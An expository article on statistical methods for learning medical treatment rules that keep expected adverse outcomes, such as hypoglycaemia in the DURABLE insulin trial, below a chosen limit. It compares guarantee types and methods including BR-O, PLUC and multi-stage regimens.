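# Certified limits on adverse outcomes in learned treatment rules

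## Treatment rules, adverse outcomes and the guarantee sought

A treatment rule is a function that takes a patient's recorded characteristics and returns a treatment. Statisticians learn such rules from data on past patients, usually by searching for the rule that would give the best average result on a main health outcome. Treatments can also cause adverse outcomes. For example, doctors prescribe insulin to lower blood sugar, but it sometimes causes hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls too low. A certified limit on an adverse outcome guarantees that, with a stated probability, the learning procedure will return a rule that keeps the expected amount of that outcome below a number the user chose beforehand.

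The DURABLE trial, which compared two ways of starting insulin in type 2 diabetes, is a convenient example because several groups have used its data for this problem. Buse, Wolffenbuttel and colleagues (2011) describe the design in *The DURAbility of Basal versus Lispro mix 75/25 insulin Efficacy (DURABLE) Trial*. Between 2005 and 2009, 242 centres in 11 countries enrolled 2,091 patients aged 30 to 80 who had never used insulin. All had an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months) above 7.0% despite taking at least two oral drugs. The investigators randomised 1,045 patients to lispro mix 75/25, a premixed insulin injected twice a day, and 1,046 to glargine, a long-acting insulin injected once a day. They randomised within each country and balanced the arms for two classes of oral drug. Patients and their doctors knew which insulin the patient was taking.

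*DURAbility of basal versus lispro mix 75/25 insulin efficacy (DURABLE) trial* (2009) reports results after 24 weeks. HbA1c, the main outcome, fell slightly more on lispro mix than on glargine (1.8 against 1.7 percentage points, P = 0.005). Hypoglycaemia, the adverse outcome, was also more frequent on lispro mix (28.0 against 23.1 episodes per patient per year, P = 0.007).

*Risk controlled decision trees and random forests for precision medicine* (Doubleday, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) later used the trial to learn treatment rules, and its numbers differ somewhat. It reports an enrolment of 2,187 and keeps 1,498 patients, 744 on lispro mix and 754 on glargine, after excluding those with incomplete follow-up or extreme values. In that sample, HbA1c fell by 1.87 points on lispro mix and 1.79 on glargine, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .300). Patients averaged 0.0741 hypoglycaemic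 events a day on lispro mix and 0.0568 on glargine (P < .001), or about 27 and 21 a year.

A rule that maximises benefit alone takes no account of those six extra events. *Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as estimating the expected difference in the main outcome between the two treatments for patients with given characteristics, then treating wherever that difference is positive. A patient whose HbA1c is expected to improve by a hundredth of a point more on lispro mix therefore gets it, however prone she is to hypoglycaemia.

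### Estimating what a rule would do

Write X for the covariates (the characteristics the rule may use), A for the treatment a patient received (1 for lispro mix, 0 for glargine), Y for the main outcome and H for the adverse loss, here hypoglycaemic events per day. Each patient has two potential adverse losses: h(1), the loss she would have on lispro mix, and h(0), the loss she would have on glargine. A rule π selects one of them for each patient, and its expected adverse loss is the average over the whole patient population:

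H(π) = E[ h(π(X)) ]

Nobody observes both h(1) and h(0) for the same person, so estimating H(π) from data requires assumptions. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) states the three usual assumptions.

- **Consistency.** The recorded loss is the potential loss for the treatment the patient actually received, H = h(A), and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This is less innocent than it looks. In DURABLE "lispro mix" meant 10 units twice daily to start, then dose changes under a fixed algorithm, with an outside committee reviewing them for the first six months. A clinic that adjusts doses more loosely is giving a different treatment under the same name.
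- **No hidden confounding.** Among patients with the same covariates, the treatment received is independent of the potential outcomes. Randomisation secures this. In routine records it can fail, for instance when doctors steer frail patients towards one insulin for reasons they never write down.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either treatment. The probability that a patient with covariates x received treatment a is the propensity, p(a|x), and it must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

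In a randomised trial the investigators know the propensity. With observational data the analyst must estimate it and use knowledge of the field to justify the second assumption. Even in DURABLE, that assumption may not fully hold once patients with incomplete follow-up are excluded, since people may have left the two arms for different reasons. Doubleday and colleagues found the retained groups well balanced at baseline, which is reassuring about the characteristics the trial recorded.

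Under these assumptions there is a simple formula for the expected adverse loss of any rule, including one that no doctor has ever followed:

H(π) = E[ H · 1(A = π(X)) / p(A|X) ]

The indicator 1(A = π(X)) equals 1 for patients whose actual treatment matches the rule's recommendation and 0 otherwise. Among patients with covariates x, only the matching ones contribute, and they make up a fraction p(π(x)|x) of the group. By consistency, their recorded losses are values of h(π(x)). With no hidden confounding, they are typical of everyone with covariates x, so their average loss is the average of h(π(x)) in the whole group. Dividing by p(π(x)|x) cancels the fraction, and overlap ensures that p(π(x)|x) is not zero. Averaging over x then gives H(π). This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and replacing H with Y gives the benefit of the rule.

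Here are five invented patients and a rule that gives lispro mix to anyone with a baseline HbA1c of 9.0% or more and glargine to the rest. The adverse loss is 1 if the patient had any hypoglycaemia. Suppose patients at or above the cut-off had a 0.4 chance of receiving lispro mix, and patients below it had a 0.8 chance of receiving glargine.

| Patient | Baseline HbA1c | Received | Rule recommends | Propensity of treatment received | H | Weight | H × weight |
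|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | lispro mix | lispro mix | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | glargine | glargine | 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.4 | glargine | lispro mix | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.4 | glargine | glargine | 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 10.2 | lispro mix | lispro mix | 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.5, and dividing by five patients gives an estimate of 0.50. Patient 3 had a hypoglycaemic episode, but on a treatment the rule would not have given, so the episode is not direct evidence about the rule. Patient 1 counts two and a half times, to represent similar patients who received glargine.

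Doubleday and colleagues use a variant that divides by the sum of the weights (7.5 here) instead of the number of patients, which gives 0.33. With five patients the two versions can differ widely, and a single event adds 0.5 to the version that divides by the number of patients. With many patients they converge. In a trial with equal allocation, like DURABLE, every matching patient has weight 2, and roughly half the sample contributes to the estimate for any given rule. The estimate gets much worse when propensities are small, because a matching patient who had a 1-in-20 chance of receiving her treatment has a weight of 20.

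### The guarantee

Let B(π) stand for the benefit of a rule, τ for the tolerance (the highest expected adverse loss the user accepts) and Π for the set of rules the user is willing to consider, such as small decision trees. The problem is then to

maximise B(π) over the rules in Π, subject to H(π) ≤ τ.

If H(π) were known for every rule this would be ordinary constrained optimisation. In practice the analyst has one dataset, and the learned rule, written π̂, depends on which patients happened to be in it. Another draw of patients would have given another rule with another true adverse loss. The guarantee has to take that into account, and Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, write theirs in the following form (for a somewhat different loss, discussed below):

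P( H(π̂) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is over the draw of the data, and α is the error level, often 0.05 or 0.10. A procedure with this property has a certificate. In papers and product descriptions, the claim that a method "controls" harm often means something weaker.

The weakest guarantee is that the learned rule's estimated adverse loss is below τ in the data used to learn it. This offers almost no assurance, because a search over thousands of candidate rules favours both good rules and rules whose estimated adverse loss happens to be too low. The closer the selected rule's estimated loss is to τ, the more likely its true loss is to exceed τ.

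A more serious claim is that the limit holds on average over datasets, E[H(π̂)] ≤ τ. Simulations by Doubleday and colleagues show that this can fall far short of a certificate. They generated data from known formulas, learned a rule, measured its adverse loss on 20,000 fresh patients, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. In one setting, with a tolerance of 2.50 and 1,000 training patients, their decision trees had a mean adverse loss of 2.491, so the limit held on average. But the losses had a standard deviation of 0.099, and only 48% of the learned rules were below 2.50. Across all their simulations, they report that about 40 to 60% of rules were below the limit.

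That is to be expected of any method whose adverse losses scatter around the limit. To keep nine rules in ten under 2.50, a method with the same scatter would need a target about 1.28 standard deviations lower, near 2.37 if errors are roughly normal, and would lose some benefit. One competing method in the same study did average below the limit, apparently not by design. With a tolerance of 2.25, its mean adverse loss was 2.135, and 87% of its rules respected the limit. Its mean benefit was 0.572, compared with 0.597 for the paper's own random forests, which respected the limit 57% of the time.

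Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out data to attach error guarantees to any predictor. Statisticians working on it have separate names for the two claims. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) defines them as marginal risk control (on average) and (ε, δ) risk control (with high probability). Conformal risk control, a popular technique, provides only the first kind. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that its expectation is over both the calibration data and the next case. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) suggests that the high-probability version may be more relevant in practice. This seems clearly right for a hospital, which will learn one rule from one dataset and use it on thousands of patients, and so doesn't benefit from the favorable datasets that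 other hospitals might have drawn.

Neither claim implies the other at the same τ. For a non-negative loss, Markov's inequality turns an average limit into a high-probability one, but ensuring at most a 10% chance of exceeding τ this way requires keeping the average below τ/10. A certificate with α = 0.10, meanwhile, doesn't limit how bad the loss can be for the 10% of rules that may exceed τ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and τ is also 0.10, the average over datasets could in principle be as high as 0.19. Ek and Zachariah offer both kinds of guarantee and call the average one weaker, which fairly describes how people would use it but isn't true mathematically in general.

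The error level α limits how often the procedure certifies a bad rule over many datasets, not the probability that a certified rule is bad. For example, a procedure might certify a rule on 150 of 1,000 datasets and fall back on a treatment already known to be safe on the rest. If 100 of those 150 rules exceed the tolerance, two thirds of the certified rules are bad, but the procedure still meets its guarantee at α = 0.10 because it certified a bad rule on only 10% of the datasets.

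### Averages and particular patients

Everything so far concerns a population average, which can be a poor guide to an individual patient's risk. If a fifth of patients have a 30% chance of an adverse event under a rule and the rest have a 5% chance, the expected adverse loss is 0.10. The rule then meets a tolerance of 0.10 exactly, even though the high-risk fifth face three times that risk.

Hypoglycaemia in DURABLE was at least this uneven. In the 24-week report, patients on lispro mix had a mean of 28.0 episodes per year, with a standard deviation of 41.6. For up to two more years, Buse and colleagues followed the patients who had reached their HbA1c goal. At the end of that phase, the mean rate on lispro mix was 18.6 episodes per patient per year, but the median was zero. At least half the patients had therefore recorded no episode in the last interval between visits, and all the episodes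 occurred among the rest.

One response is to impose separate limits on subgroups, which Ek and Zachariah recommend where groups defined by age or socioeconomic status have very different risks. The supplement to *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) explains that a few subgroup limits can be handled with the same mathematics as a single limit, though small groups give imprecise estimates. A limit at every value of the covariates is much harder, because a continuous covariate such as age creates infinitely many constraints. Even that limit would apply only to an average across people with the same covariate values.

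### Which quantity to limit

The most direct choice is to limit the total expected adverse loss H(π), as in Doubleday and colleagues. This requires a recorded adverse outcome and a number that clinicians can interpret, such as events per patient per year.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues limit the excess over the control treatment, which is H(π) minus the loss if everyone received control. Giving everyone the control has an excess of zero, so at least one rule always satisfies the limit. In DURABLE, with glargine as the control, giving everyone lispro mix has an excess of 0.0173 events a day. Within one population, adding the control group's loss to a limit on the excess gives an equivalent limit on the total. The two limits are no longer equivalent when the rule is used in a different population. In a hospital whose patients have twice as much hypoglycaemia on any insulin, a limit on the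 total may be impossible to meet, whereas a limit on the excess can still be met, though it allows the high background rate. Their method also assumes that the treatment makes the adverse event more likely for every type of patient, which is a natural assumption when comparing a drug with no drug but much less obvious when comparing two insulins.

Ek and Zachariah limit something else again: the share of treated patients who do not benefit. They start from treatments whose side effects one cannot weigh on the same scale as recovery, such as aggressive cancer therapy, and count as unnecessary harm every case where a patient underwent the treatment and did not recover. (The abstract of the conference version of *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* puts it more mildly, as a waste of resources that may also expose patients to adverse effects.)

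In the main example, the chance of not recovering is 80% without treatment at any age. With treatment, it rises from 0% at age 30 to 50% at age 80. Treatment improves everyone's odds, so the rule that maximises recovery treats everyone. With ages spread evenly over that range, a quarter of the treated then fail to recover. If the user will tolerate failure in only a fifth of those treated, the rule has to stop treating at age 70, and the share of the whole population that does not recover rises from 25% to 32%. Whether the lower failure rate among the treated justifies that rise depends entirely on how bad the treatment is to undergo, which the example's data do not cover.

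My main reservation about using failure to benefit as a measure of harm is that it ignores side effects. A patient who recovers with severe side effects counts as a success, and one who neither recovers nor has side effects counts as harmed. In DURABLE, the choice of measure can change which treatment appears less harmful. The 24-week report found that 47.5% of patients on lispro mix and 40.3% on glargine got their HbA1c below 7.0%. If that is the definition of benefit, failure to benefit was lower on lispro mix, but hypoglycaemia was lower on glargine. If a study recorded the adverse outcome, it is better to use it, and Ek and Zachariah note that their method can handle a separate adverse loss. They also note that the earlier constrained methods, including that of Doubleday and colleagues, provide no certificate.

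Some authors limit the counterfactual harm rate, the share of patients who do worse under the rule than they would have under control. This rate depends on both potential outcomes of the same person and raises problems of its own.

A limit on hypoglycaemia also has to specify which episodes count. The trial counted any glucose reading of 70 mg/dL or less, or symptoms, and by that definition lispro mix is worse. It is better for episodes at night, at 8.9 a year against 11.4, so a limit on nocturnal hypoglycaemia would favour lispro mix, while a limit on all hypoglycaemia would restrict it. Severe episodes, where the patient needs someone else's help, arguably matter most, but they were too rare (0.10 a year against 0.03, P = 0.167) for the trial to separate the arms. The comparison also depends on the time window. Buse and colleagues found no difference in overall hypoglycaemia in the later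 maintenance phase, although only patients who had reached their goal entered it.

### Choosing the tolerance

The choice of τ is a clinical judgement about how much of the adverse outcome is acceptable. Statistics can inform that judgement, but no formula can replace it. The averages under existing treatments are natural starting points. For DURABLE, Doubleday and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.063, 0.065 and 0.067 events a day, all between the glargine average of 0.0568 and the lispro mix average of 0.0741. A tolerance of 0.065 is about 24 events per patient per year, the same rate as giving lispro mix to a randomly chosen 47% of patients and glargine to the rest. A learned rule is worth having only if it achieves better HbA1c results than this random assignment.

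In one simulation by Doubleday and colleagues, the truth is known, so one can tabulate the best any rule could do as the limit is relaxed. The benefit of 2.30 in the first row follows from their formulas.

| Tolerance τ | Patients treated | Best achievable benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0% | 2.30 |
| 2.20 | 27% | 3.12 |
| 2.50 | 39% | 3.38 |
| 2.80 | 49% | 3.46 |
| No limit (adverse loss 3.20) | 60% | 3.50 |

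Most of the benefit comes at low tolerances. Removing a limit of 2.80 adds 0.4 to the adverse loss and only 0.04 to the benefit, and I suspect few clinicians would accept that trade-off. With real data the curve is an estimate, so clinicians should draw it from earlier studies or from patients set aside for the purpose, and fix τ before anyone computes the certificate. Trying several tolerances and reporting the one that gives the most appealing rule changes the procedure, so the stated α may no longer apply.

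The table also shows the floor. In that simulation treatment raises the adverse loss of every patient, so the lowest possible value is 1.90, with nobody treated, and a tolerance of 1.80 would ask for a rule that does not exist. In general the lowest loss any rule can achieve comes from giving each patient whichever treatment has the lower expected adverse loss given her covariates:

lowest H(π) = E[ min( E[h(0)|X], E[h(1)|X] ) ]

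This floor is never higher than the lower of the two arm averages. In the DURABLE sample it is at most about 0.057, and lower if some recognisable group of patients has less hypoglycaemia on lispro mix than on glargine. If Π contains only simple rules, the floor within Π may be higher. Certification also needs τ to be somewhat above the floor, because the analyst has to show from a finite sample that the true loss is below τ, and a rule whose loss equals τ will rarely pass such a test.

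## Finding the most beneficial rule under a harm limit

When the tolerance is too low to treat everyone who would benefit, a rule can treat only some of them. Wang, Fu and Zeng (2018) derived the best way to select these patients in *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules in Consideration of Benefit and Risk*. They rank patients by the treatment's benefit per unit of added risk, then treat from the top of the ranking until the tolerance is used up. They applied the method to DURABLE.

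### The benefit-risk ratio

Let y(1) and y(0) be a patient's potential main outcomes with and without treatment, alongside the potential adverse losses h(1) and h(0). For patients with covariates x, define the gain in benefit and the added risk:

b(x) = E[ y(1) − y(0) | X = x ]

r(x) = E[ h(1) − h(0) | X = x ]

Some patients are easy. If treatment helps and adds no risk, treat; if it adds risk and doesn't help, don't. The conflict arises when b(x) and r(x) are both positive. (They can also both be negative, in which case the control is the riskier and more beneficial option, and the same argument applies with the labels swapped.)

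Now let π(x) be a probability of treatment, so that a rule may treat some patients by lot. Its benefit and expected adverse loss are then

B(π) = E[y(0)] + E[ π(X) b(X) ]

H(π) = E[h(0)] + E[ π(X) r(X) ]

We can handle the limit by maximising B(π) − λ(H(π) − τ), which subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of adverse loss above τ. This penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Each patient now contributes π(x)(b(x) − λr(x)), so the best rule treats a patient when b(x) exceeds λr(x). Where treatment adds risk, this means treating when b(x)/r(x) exceeds λ.

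With λ = 0 the rule treats everyone who gains. If that already respects the tolerance, the limit costs nothing. Otherwise, raise λ. Patients with low ratios drop out and the adverse loss falls, until at some value λ* it equals τ. Call the resulting rule π*. To see that no permitted rule π has more benefit, write the difference as

B(π*) − B(π) = E[ (π*(X) − π(X)) (b(X) − λ*r(X)) ] + λ*( H(π*) − H(π) )

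The expectation cannot be negative. Where b − λ*r is positive, π* always treats, so π* − π is at least zero. Where b − λ*r is negative, π* never treats, so π* − π is at most zero. The product of the two factors is therefore at least zero in both cases. The last term cannot be negative either, because the adverse loss of π* is exactly τ and that of π is at most τ.

Wang, Fu and Zeng compare their proof to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. A test should detect a real effect as often as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The lemma shows that the best such test declares an effect wherever the data are sufficiently more likely with an effect than without one. The benefit gain corresponds to the probability of the data with an effect, the added risk to their probability without one, and the tolerance to the false-alarm rate. If many patients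 share the ratio λ*, treating all of them may exceed the tolerance, while treating none may leave some of it unused. The exact optimum then treats a fraction of them at random, just as a Neyman-Pearson test on discrete data may have to decide at random at its threshold.

In an example with four equally large groups of patients, the benefit is the chance of recovery, the control risk is 0.05 in every group, and τ = 0.07.

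| Group | Benefit gain | Added risk | Ratio | Share treated | Added to population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 100% | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 100% | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 10% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |

The tolerance allows 0.02 of added risk. Treating groups 1 and 2 adds 0.0175, and the remaining 0.0025 is enough to treat a tenth of group 3, since treating the whole group would add 0.025. The threshold λ* is therefore group 3's ratio, 1. Among 1,000 patients, the rule treats 525 and produces 90 more recoveries and 20 more adverse events than treating nobody. Treating everyone would produce 117.5 more recoveries and 62.5 more adverse events than treating nobody, and would raise the risk to 0.1125.

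Few clinics would use a lottery to decide which patients in group 3 to treat. Leaving the whole group untreated results in 2.5 fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients and keeps the risk at 0.0675, which seems a small loss for a rule that gives similar patients the same decision. When the ratio varies continuously from patient to patient, ties have probability zero and no lottery is needed.

### A limit or a price

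Instead of setting a limit, one could maximise a composite score, benefit minus w times adverse loss, where w is the weight given to harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, object that the choice of score is often subjective and that the resulting rule does not strictly control risk. Supporters of limits add that a limit means clinicians don't have to say how many hypoglycaemic episodes a one-point reduction in HbA1c would justify.

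The theorem weakens that last argument. A composite score leads to treatment whenever b(x) exceeds w·r(x), which is the constrained rule with w in place of λ*. Setting a limit therefore also determines how many recoveries are given up, at the margin, to avoid one adverse event. In the four-group example, that number is three at a tolerance of 0.06, one at 0.07, and a quarter at 0.10.

In the DURABLE sample that Doubleday and colleagues analysed, lispro mix lowered HbA1c by 0.08 points more than glargine and caused about 6.3 more hypoglycaemic episodes a year. That is an average benefit of 0.013 points per extra episode. If a clinician finds that exchange absurd, she has learned something about the tolerance that would be hard to see from a figure like 0.065 events a day. Analysts who report a constrained rule should therefore report λ* as well as τ.

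A fixed harm limit and a fixed penalty on harm can lead to different treatment rules when the mix of patients changes. Suppose another hospital draws 40% of its patients from group 1, 40% from group 2 and 10% from each of the others. A score with a harm penalty of 1 still favours treating groups 1 and 2, and the risk rises to 0.078. A limit of 0.07 keeps the risk down by refusing treatment to 40% of group 2, which raises the implied penalty from 1 to 3. A safety board answerable for total harm will prefer the limit. A patient in group 2 might reasonably object that the limit makes her treatment depend on how many people like her attend the same hospital.

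A score can also express preferences that a limit on an average cannot. In *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Lei and Qu combine several side effects into a burden between 0 and 1, weighted by severity, and subtract a penalty that grows faster than the burden does:

penalty(burden) = ρ · (exp(ξ · burden) − 1) / (exp(ξ) − 1)

Here ρ is the penalty at full burden and ξ sets the curvature. With ξ = 3, half the burden incurs only 18% of the full penalty, so one patient with a heavy burden adds more to the penalty than two patients with half that burden each. Under a limit on the average burden, these two cases count equally.

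Lei and Qu also allow a limit on each side effect, with or without a limit on the score. Where no clinical threshold exists, they set each limit at 85% of the average burden in the observed data. This default is workable but no less arbitrary than a penalty weight on harm, and there may be no rule that meets the limits.

### Regression and weighted classification

The theorem assumes that b(x) and r(x) are known. Wang, Fu and Zeng offer two ways of learning a rule when these functions are unknown. BR-M, the regression method, predicts the main outcome and the adverse loss under each treatment, uses the differences between treatments to estimate b(x) and r(x), and puts these estimates into the ratio rule. The analyst then chooses λ so that the estimated adverse loss equals τ.

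BR-M is simple and quick, but its rule depends on accurate regressions. Suppose the regression estimates the added risk in group 2 at 0.03 instead of the true 0.05. Treating 30% of group 3 then appears to fit within the tolerance. If the analyst checks the limit with the same regression, the estimated risk is 0.07, but the true risk is 0.075. The theorem proves that the ratio rule is optimal when it uses the true b(x) and r(x), but not when it uses estimates.

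BR-O searches for a good rule directly, without modelling the two differences. It starts from the inverse-probability-weighted estimate of benefit. Only patients whose treatment matches the rule count towards that estimate, so maximising it is a classification problem. The label is the treatment each patient received, and errors are weighted more heavily for patients who did well. If the treatment A is coded as +1 or −1 and the rule follows the sign of a score f(x), the treatment matches the rule when A·f(X) is positive.

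Counting matches exactly makes the search intractable, because the count jumps whenever a patient's score crosses zero. BR-O replaces the jumps with easier functions. For the benefit it uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − A·f(X)), the same function that support vector machines use for classification. For the adverse loss it uses a shifted ramp:

- a patient whose treatment matches the rule counts fully;
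- a patient who misses a match by η or more does not count;
- between these, her weight falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.

With η = 0.1, a patient whose A·f(X) is −0.05 counts half, even though the rule would have given her the other treatment. If the adverse loss is non-negative, the ramp is therefore cautious: it can overstate the weighted estimate in the training data but never understate it. Any overstatement shrinks as η does.

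The ramp is not convex, so the algorithm solves the problem in steps. It writes the ramp as a difference of two convex functions, replaces the subtracted one with a straight-line approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting quadratic programme, and repeats. This can be slow. For a two-stage version, Liu and colleagues report median times of 3 to 5 minutes for one fit with 200 patients and 8 to 19 minutes with 400, before any tuning.

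In their analysis of DURABLE, Wang, Fu and Zeng identified baseline HbA1c, body mass index and fasting blood glucose as the three most important of 18 characteristics for choosing between the insulins. They found that hypoglycaemia was under control in both the training and the test data. As a benchmark for the HbA1c results, random assignment that just meets a tolerance of 0.065 events a day would lower HbA1c by about 1.83 points on average, compared with 1.87 if everyone received lispro mix. The limit therefore reduces the achievable improvement in HbA1c by at most about 0.04 points relative to giving everyone lispro mix.

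Liu and colleagues note that the 2018 paper gave no theoretical justification for the learning method itself. They prove that BR-O is Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and no restriction on the score, the hinge and the ramp lead to the same rule as exact counting for any η between 0 and 1. The proof requires a tolerance strictly between the floor and the adverse loss of the unconstrained rule, and a ratio b(x)/r(x) that varies continuously. They also prove that, with finite data, the adverse loss is with high probability at most τ plus an error term, which at best shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. But the theorem leaves a constant in this term unspecified, so a user cannot calculate how far to lower the target to obtain a certificate.

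### PLUC and observational data

BR-O was designed for randomised trials, while PLUC (Policy Learning Under Constraint), from Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, is meant for routine records. PLUC limits the excess of adverse outcomes over control and works in five steps.

1. Split the patients at random into three equal parts. In part one, estimate the outcome, the adverse event and the propensity with an ensemble of machine-learning methods.
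2. In part two, look for a score ψ(x) between −1 and 1 that minimises E[ψ² − 2ψb] + λ(excess risk − tolerance). Without the penalty, the best score is b(x) itself. A further function converts the score into a probability of treatment. In its simplest form this is (1 + ψ)/2.
3. Minimise with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It starts from treating nobody, finds the simple logistic score that would improve the criterion fastest, mixes it into the current solution and repeats, 40 times in the simulations. A mixture of permitted scores is always permitted, so the algorithm never has to correct its course.
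4. Adjust the predictions. Machine-learning models tuned to predict outcomes can give a biased value of the criterion. The targeting step shifts the predictions slightly, using the propensities, until the estimated bias is zero at every solution found so far. The algorithm then minimises again.
5. In part three, calculate for each candidate a 95% upper confidence bound on the excess risk (a number meant to lie above the true value 95% of the time) and a similar lower bound on the benefit. Among candidates whose upper bound respects the tolerance, choose the one with the highest lower bound on benefit. If there are none, treat nobody.

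With the simple conversion and no restriction on the shape of the score, step 2 leads back to the ratio rule, because the minimiser is ψ = b − λr/4, which is positive exactly when b/r exceeds λ/4. However, the conversion turns this score into a probability of treatment rather than a yes-or-no decision. A patient whose chance of recovery rises by 20 percentage points has a score of 0.2 before any penalty, and so gets the treatment with a probability of only 0.6. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also use a cut-off to convert the probabilities into yes-or-no recommendations, which often brought more benefit in their simulations but with more variation between runs.

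The search is reliable because of convexity, which depends on the method's assumption that treatment raises everyone's adverse risk. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the Frank-Wolfe algorithm converges to the minimum of its criterion, but this does not establish whether the selected rule respects the harm limit.

The upper bounds in step 5 come closer to a certificate than anything in BR-M or BR-O, but they still fall short of one. Each has a 5% error rate in large samples, but the simulations allow up to 50 candidates (ten values of λ and five conversions), and the method does not adjust for choosing among them. If 50 independent candidates were each just over the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is 92%. PLUC's candidates are very similar to one another, so the real chance is surely far lower, but nobody has shown it to be 5%. The method also fits its prediction models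 on the same third of the patients that it uses for the bounds, which may make the bounds too low when the models are flexible.

In the simulations, the method had to keep the excess risk below 0.1. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues generated 50 datasets at each of three sizes (3,000, 6,000 and 18,000 patients) and measured the true performance of each rule on a million simulated patients. PLUC's rules consistently stayed within the limit and came closer to the best attainable as the data grew. The elaborate targeting step made little difference, raising the average benefit in one scenario and having no noticeable effect in the others. Fifty runs are too few to rule out rare failures, since even zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

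BR-O could only run on the smallest datasets. Although it received the true propensities, it failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in the main scenario, 26 in a second and 11 in a third. When it did converge, it sometimes achieved more benefit than PLUC by breaking the limit. When the treatment hardly affected the adverse event, so that the limit didn't matter, BR-O converged every time and outperformed PLUC. The failures probably happened more because BR-O was built for trials with a few hundred patients than because the idea of weighted classification is flawed.

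PLUC's last resort is worth copying. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial, applies a Neyman-Pearson safety rule with a 10% limit on its harm rate and also uses upper confidence bounds. No threshold met the limit in any of its three simulated scenarios, so the procedure returned the best attainable threshold, which still had a harm rate of around 40% in the scenario where patients' responses differed most. A user who doesn't read the details could mistake this for a rule that met the limit.

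### Several stages of treatment

Diabetes care involves a series of decisions. In DURABLE, patients whose HbA1c was still above 7.0% after 24 weeks were randomised again. Those on glargine went on to either lispro mix or basal-bolus therapy, which combines a long-acting insulin with injections at meals. Those on lispro mix went on to either basal-bolus therapy or a different premixed insulin three times a day.

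Liu and colleagues extend BR-O to such sequences and call the extension BR-DTR (benefit-risk dynamic treatment regimen). They aim to maximise the total benefit over all stages while keeping the expected adverse loss at each stage below that stage's tolerance. They learn the last rule first, then each earlier rule on the assumption that patients will follow the later ones.

A limit complicates this because the adverse loss at stage two depends on which patients reach that stage and in what condition, which in turn depends on the rule at stage one. Liu and colleagues address this by assuming acute risk, meaning that the adverse loss at each stage depends on the most recent treatment but not on earlier ones. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when toxicity accumulates. They also assume overlap and no hidden confounding at every stage, which repeated randomisation secures.

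Acute risk alone does not ensure that the second-stage limit holds for the learned rules. The method's limit applies to the mixture of histories in the trial, and a learned first rule may produce a different mixture. Suppose that at stage two an intensive treatment always causes an episode and a mild one never does, and that the second rule gives the intensive treatment to exactly those patients who had intensive treatment at stage one. In a trial that randomised stage one equally, the estimated second-stage loss of this rule is 0.5. If the first rule gives everyone intensive treatment, the actual loss is 1, even though acute risk still holds.

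In one simulation setting with 400 training patients and a limit of 1.4 at both stages, BR-DTR's median adverse loss over 600 repetitions was 1.400 at stage one and 1.410 at stage two. A method that ignored the limits had medians of 2.678 and 2.149. BR-DTR removed most of the excess over the limits, but about half its rules still exceeded the stage-one limit and more than half exceeded the stage-two limit.

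For DURABLE, Liu and colleagues used 579 patients from the second randomisation and 781 who had reached their goal and stayed on their first insulin, which they assumed was right for those patients. They trained on half the patients, tested on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They log-transformed the number of hypoglycaemic episodes per four weeks because some counts were extremely large. Limiting the average logarithm protects patients less than limiting the average number of episodes, because it gives less weight to the patients who have the most episodes.

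| Stage one limit | Stage two limit | HbA1c reduction | Stage one loss | Stage two loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.713 | 1.040 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.620 | 0.922 | 0.347 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.598 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.547 | 0.929 | 0.311 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.471 | 0.844 | 0.311 |

Without limits, the learned rule assigned everyone lispro mix, followed by the thrice-daily premixed insulin for those who missed the goal. A stage-one limit of 1.005 cut the share starting on lispro mix to 50.7%. The rule recommended it less often as baseline HbA1c rose, from 62.7% of patients between 7 and 8 to 46.3% of those between 9 and 10. With the stage-two limit, every patient who missed the goal was assigned basal-bolus therapy.

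The median losses over the 100 splits, shown in the table, are all within their limits, but the losses varied widely between splits. With limits of 1.005 and 0.334, half the splits had a stage-one loss more than 0.102 away from the median of 0.929. If the scatter is roughly symmetrical, at least a quarter of the splits had a loss above 1.03 on the test patients, which is over the limit. Some of that scatter comes from the small test halves, which contain only a few hundred patients each, so one cannot tell from these figures how many of the rules truly exceeded the limit.

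## Decision trees and rule lists that respect a harm limit

BR-M and BR-O produce weighted sums of patient characteristics, and PLUC produces a mixture of many such sums. A doctor looking at 18 coefficients cannot easily tell whether they make medical sense. Decision trees and rule lists replace the coefficients with a few yes-or-no questions.

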